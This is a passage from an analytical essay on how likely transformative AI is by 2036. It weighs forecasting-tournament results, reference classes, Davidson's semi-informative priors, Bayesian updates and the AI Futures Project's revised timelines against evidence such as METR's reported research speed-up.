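| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about a thirtieth of what the superforecasters had predicted and a sixtieth of what the experts had. Adjusting all the forecasts for excessive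 optimism would have improved the ones about green technology but made the ones about AI worse.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group did better than a forecast of no change. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about rare events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. A forecast of no change would still have missed every AI result in the table.

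The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was also low, at about 0.4 percent, compared with about 3 percent among the AI experts. The missed milestones don't refute the lower figure, because they are mainly evidence about whether very powerful AI will arrive by 2100, and the estimate also depends on the chance that such AI then kills everyone. To use invented figures, a superforecaster who gave arrival a 50 percent chance and extinction after arrival a 0.8 percent chance would estimate 0.4 percent overall, and becoming certain of arrival would only double that. Faster progress could also leave less time to make AI safe, which would raise the estimate further, but test scores can't show by how much.

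The tournament doesn't support the superforecasters' low estimates either, because accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk. A sharper test of their views on timing comes in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that by then the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that human-level AI exists, and the experts gave a 9 percent chance.

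### Which technologies does AI belong with?

Calling AI a heralded revolution puts it in a reference class with fusion power and the flying car. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to compare it with electricity. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, rejects both comparisons. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and will then become so capable that limits drawn from ordinary technologies no longer apply.

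AI may turn out to speed up its own development, but a forecaster can't remove it from a reference class because of that expectation alone. Signs that it is already doing so are better treated as evidence to weigh after choosing a starting probability. The available reference classes give very different starting probabilities.

| Reference class | Record | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| All heralded technologies | 37 percent of Mullins's technology forecasts came true near their date | Doesn't measure transformative effects |
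| Computing and communication | About 80 percent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts came true within 33 years, but none of Simon's four AI predictions did within ten | Same drawback, and the two results are too far apart to average |
| Technologies already on sale | Electric cars went from about 4 to 25 percent of new sales in five years, but nuclear capacity in 2000 was a tenth of the IAEA's forecast | Examples, not a count |

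People can already buy AI, and the open question is how much change it will bring, so it best fits the last class, which has the least data.

### Davidson's starting point

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to find a starting point by combining several classes. He was forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as programs able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AGI would probably lead to transformative AI, but because his definition concerns what programs can do, AGI could arrive some years before the economy changed.

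Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns only how much effort and computing power the field has used and that nobody has built AGI. Using Laplace's rule of succession, this person would estimate a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036. But the rule assumes a 50 percent chance of success in the first year, which is far too high for so hard a problem.

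Davidson replaced that assumption with a first-year chance of 1 in X. In the simplest version of his model, after n years without success, the chance of success within the next m years is

m ÷ (X + n + m − 1)

To choose X, he listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, which took a median of 75 years. Because he had picked only successes, he adjusted downwards and assumed that a field with such a goal has a 25 percent chance of reaching it within a century, which makes X about 300. As a check, he considered how rarely any technology transforms work and society, which suggested a first-year chance below 1 in 130. Mathematical conjectures had a similar chance of being settled each year, about 1 in 170, though he thought them the least relevant comparison.

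With X = 300, 64 years of failure by the end of 2020 and 16 years to go, the formula gives 16 ÷ 379, or 4.2 percent. Davidson then tried counting researchers' work or computing power instead of years. Both were growing quickly, so the next 16 years would contain many more "attempts", and his central estimates rose to 8 and 15 percent. He then weighted the versions together, allowed for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Other assumptions he found plausible gave between 1 and 18 percent for 2036.

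His most useful result for the skeptical argument is that 64 years without AGI lower its yearly chance only slightly, from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Past failure alone therefore doesn't justify giving AGI much less than a 5 percent chance by 2036. That would also require a reason to think AGI was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years, or some other evidence against it.

One commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objected to the method because research has no clear "first trial" to assign a probability to. Another, responding to Open Philanthropy's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, pointed out that the same reasoning should apply to mind reading and greatly extended lifespans. Davidson had anticipated this second problem and capped the first-year chance partly so that applying his method to every such project wouldn't predict an implausible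 number of revolutions per decade.

Six more years have passed without AGI as Davidson defines it. In the yearly version, this lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 2.6 percent (10 ÷ 379), because fewer years remain. But the estimate still leaves out that AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics and become a large business. Davidson offered his figure as a starting point that other evidence should change, and far more of that evidence exists now than in 2021.

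### Can the evidence outweigh the base rate?

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in belief. A forecaster converts the starting probability into odds, then multiplies those odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

A base rate of 1 in 10 for transformative AI by 2036, close to Davidson's 8 percent, gives odds of 1 to 9. If the evidence is five times as likely when arrival is near as when it isn't, the odds become 5 to 9, and the probability is 5 ÷ 14, or about 36 percent. Counting cases gives the same answer. If 10 of 100 technologies will transform the economy within a decade, and a certain sign appears beforehand in half of those 10 and a tenth of the other 90, then 14 technologies show the sign. Only five of the 14 will transform the economy.

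The skeptic's conclusion holds in this example, because the technology is still more likely to miss the date than to meet it, but it doesn't hold for every choice of reference class.

| Starting chance | Evidence 2 times likelier | 5 times likelier | 20 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% (Davidson's yearly version, brought up to date) | 5% | 12% | 35% |
| 10% | 18% | 36% | 69% |
| 37% (Mullins's technology forecasts) | 54% | 75% | 92% |
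| 80% (Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts) | 89% | 95% | 99% |

The one-in-ten figure is a judgement. It is well below Mullins's 37 percent because a technology has to arrive before it can transform the economy, and fewer technologies get that far.

To justify the factor of five, a forecaster has to consider how often the same evidence would appear if transformation were still decades away. Famous proofs are weak evidence by this test because both sides would predict roughly the same thing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly.

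Confidence inside the industry is also weak evidence, since fusion physicists were just as confident in 1956. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, is slightly stronger evidence. It says the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research and asks the American government to help develop ways to slow that work. People who only wanted to promote their employers' products would be unlikely to ask for that.

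The best candidate for evidence that transformative AI is imminent is METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's research. If AI is going to transform the economy by 2036, it could well be helping to build its successors by now, so a forecaster might put the chance of seeing this speedup at 50 percent. If transformation is decades away, the chance should be lower, perhaps 10 percent. These guesses favor transformation by 2036 by a factor of five, but nobody has measured either chance.

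The finding could also be wrong. Other reasonable ways of analysing METR's data give a speed-up of 1.1 to 2.9 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A speed-up of 1.1 times would hardly count as evidence. METR's lower estimate for all developers' models may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests.

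Some evidence favours the skeptic. Reports that AI has had little or no effect on profits are more likely if transformative AI is far off. If they are half as likely when it is near as when it is far off, the combined factor falls from 5 to 2.5, and the probability that it is near falls from 36 to 22 percent.

Forecasters can also exaggerate the factor by counting the same news several times. The experts gave each of the tournament's four AI results a probability two to four times as high as the superforecasters did. Multiplying those ratios would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But all four results came from the same unexpectedly fast progress in language models, so together they provide little more evidence than one result would. AI's rising revenue, mathematical proofs and coding ability also overlap as evidence.

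Someone outside the companies can therefore defend a factor of about five, but a much larger one is hard to support while METR can't publish most of its best evidence. The third premise is too strong as stated. Current evidence does justify a probability above the base rate, high enough to make transformative AI by 2036 a serious possibility but not clearly the most likely outcome.

### What forecasters expect now

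The AI Futures Project publishes the most detailed forecasts that transformative AI will arrive soon. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, during 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland recalls that this timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team started writing. FutureSearch (2025), which worked on the timeline forecast, expected superhuman coding to take about three times as long as the other forecasters expected.

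The group has revised its dates repeatedly. An "automated coder" is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its programmers than give it up. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI worth more than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Forecast made | Forecast |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
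| August 2026 | Even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 (all the authors) |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports the move in April. In August the group estimated when the automated coder would arrive in three ways, using the length of tasks AI can do, its effect on programmers' speed, and AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar answers, which Kokotajlo found encouraging. Their agreement is weaker evidence because the same people chose the inputs for all three, and the group admits that it may have unconsciously favoured its existing views.

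In his calculation from programmers' speed, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to 20 times normal speed. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026. If AI made programmers only 1.04 times as fast, the lowest figure he considered plausible, the wait would be about 45 months. If the gain doubled every ten months instead of five, the wait would be about 42 months. The result depends heavily on a recent growth rate continuing, and Goodman and Krymm made the same assumption about nuclear power in 1975.

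METR's report caused the November revision. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, putting it five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, the same group had judged that the world was moving at only 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. Even in its most aggressive forecast, the group had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 percent. The group extrapolated several recent trends and got dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028 for a superhuman AI researcher.

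Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers must work about ten times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. Part of that progress comes from growth in computing power, which would have happened anyway, so software must improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If their labour and computing power matter equally, software progress rises only with the square root of labour, so researchers must work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because easy ideas run out sooner at that pace. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

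Much follows from her reasoning if METR's estimate is right, but each step magnifies any error in that estimate. Staff reports are a weak check, because people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them. In the spring, Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain in coding, while METR's study of programmers measured a gain of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thought was probably too low.

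OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it announced that it had achieved its previous goal, an "automated research intern". The 2028 date is a target rather than a forecast, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, has said that OpenAI may miss it. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. Amodei, who heads a company that sells AI, claims only that this is possible and gives no probability.

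In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives even odds that it will take less than four years to get from AI that can do 90 percent of office and other knowledge work to AI plainly smarter than the greatest human experts in most fields. He expects ordinary companies to need longer than that to adopt the earlier AI, so they may still be adapting when much more capable systems appear. If he is right, the slow spread of today's products is a poor guide to the effects of later ones.

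The AI Futures Project also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. A 1-in-10 chance spread evenly over ten years leaves about 1.2 percent for the 14 months between their forecast and that date. Raising 1.2 percent to 50 percent, the midpoint of their range, takes evidence about 80 times more likely if such AI arrives by then than if it doesn't. Watching a process almost finish can provide evidence that strong, but a speed-up that could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times does not.

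Their forecasts also assume that nobody substantially slows AI down on purpose. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimates in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A delay that small couldn't explain why a forecast for 2027 failed, but a long industry-wide pause would leave the forecasts untested.
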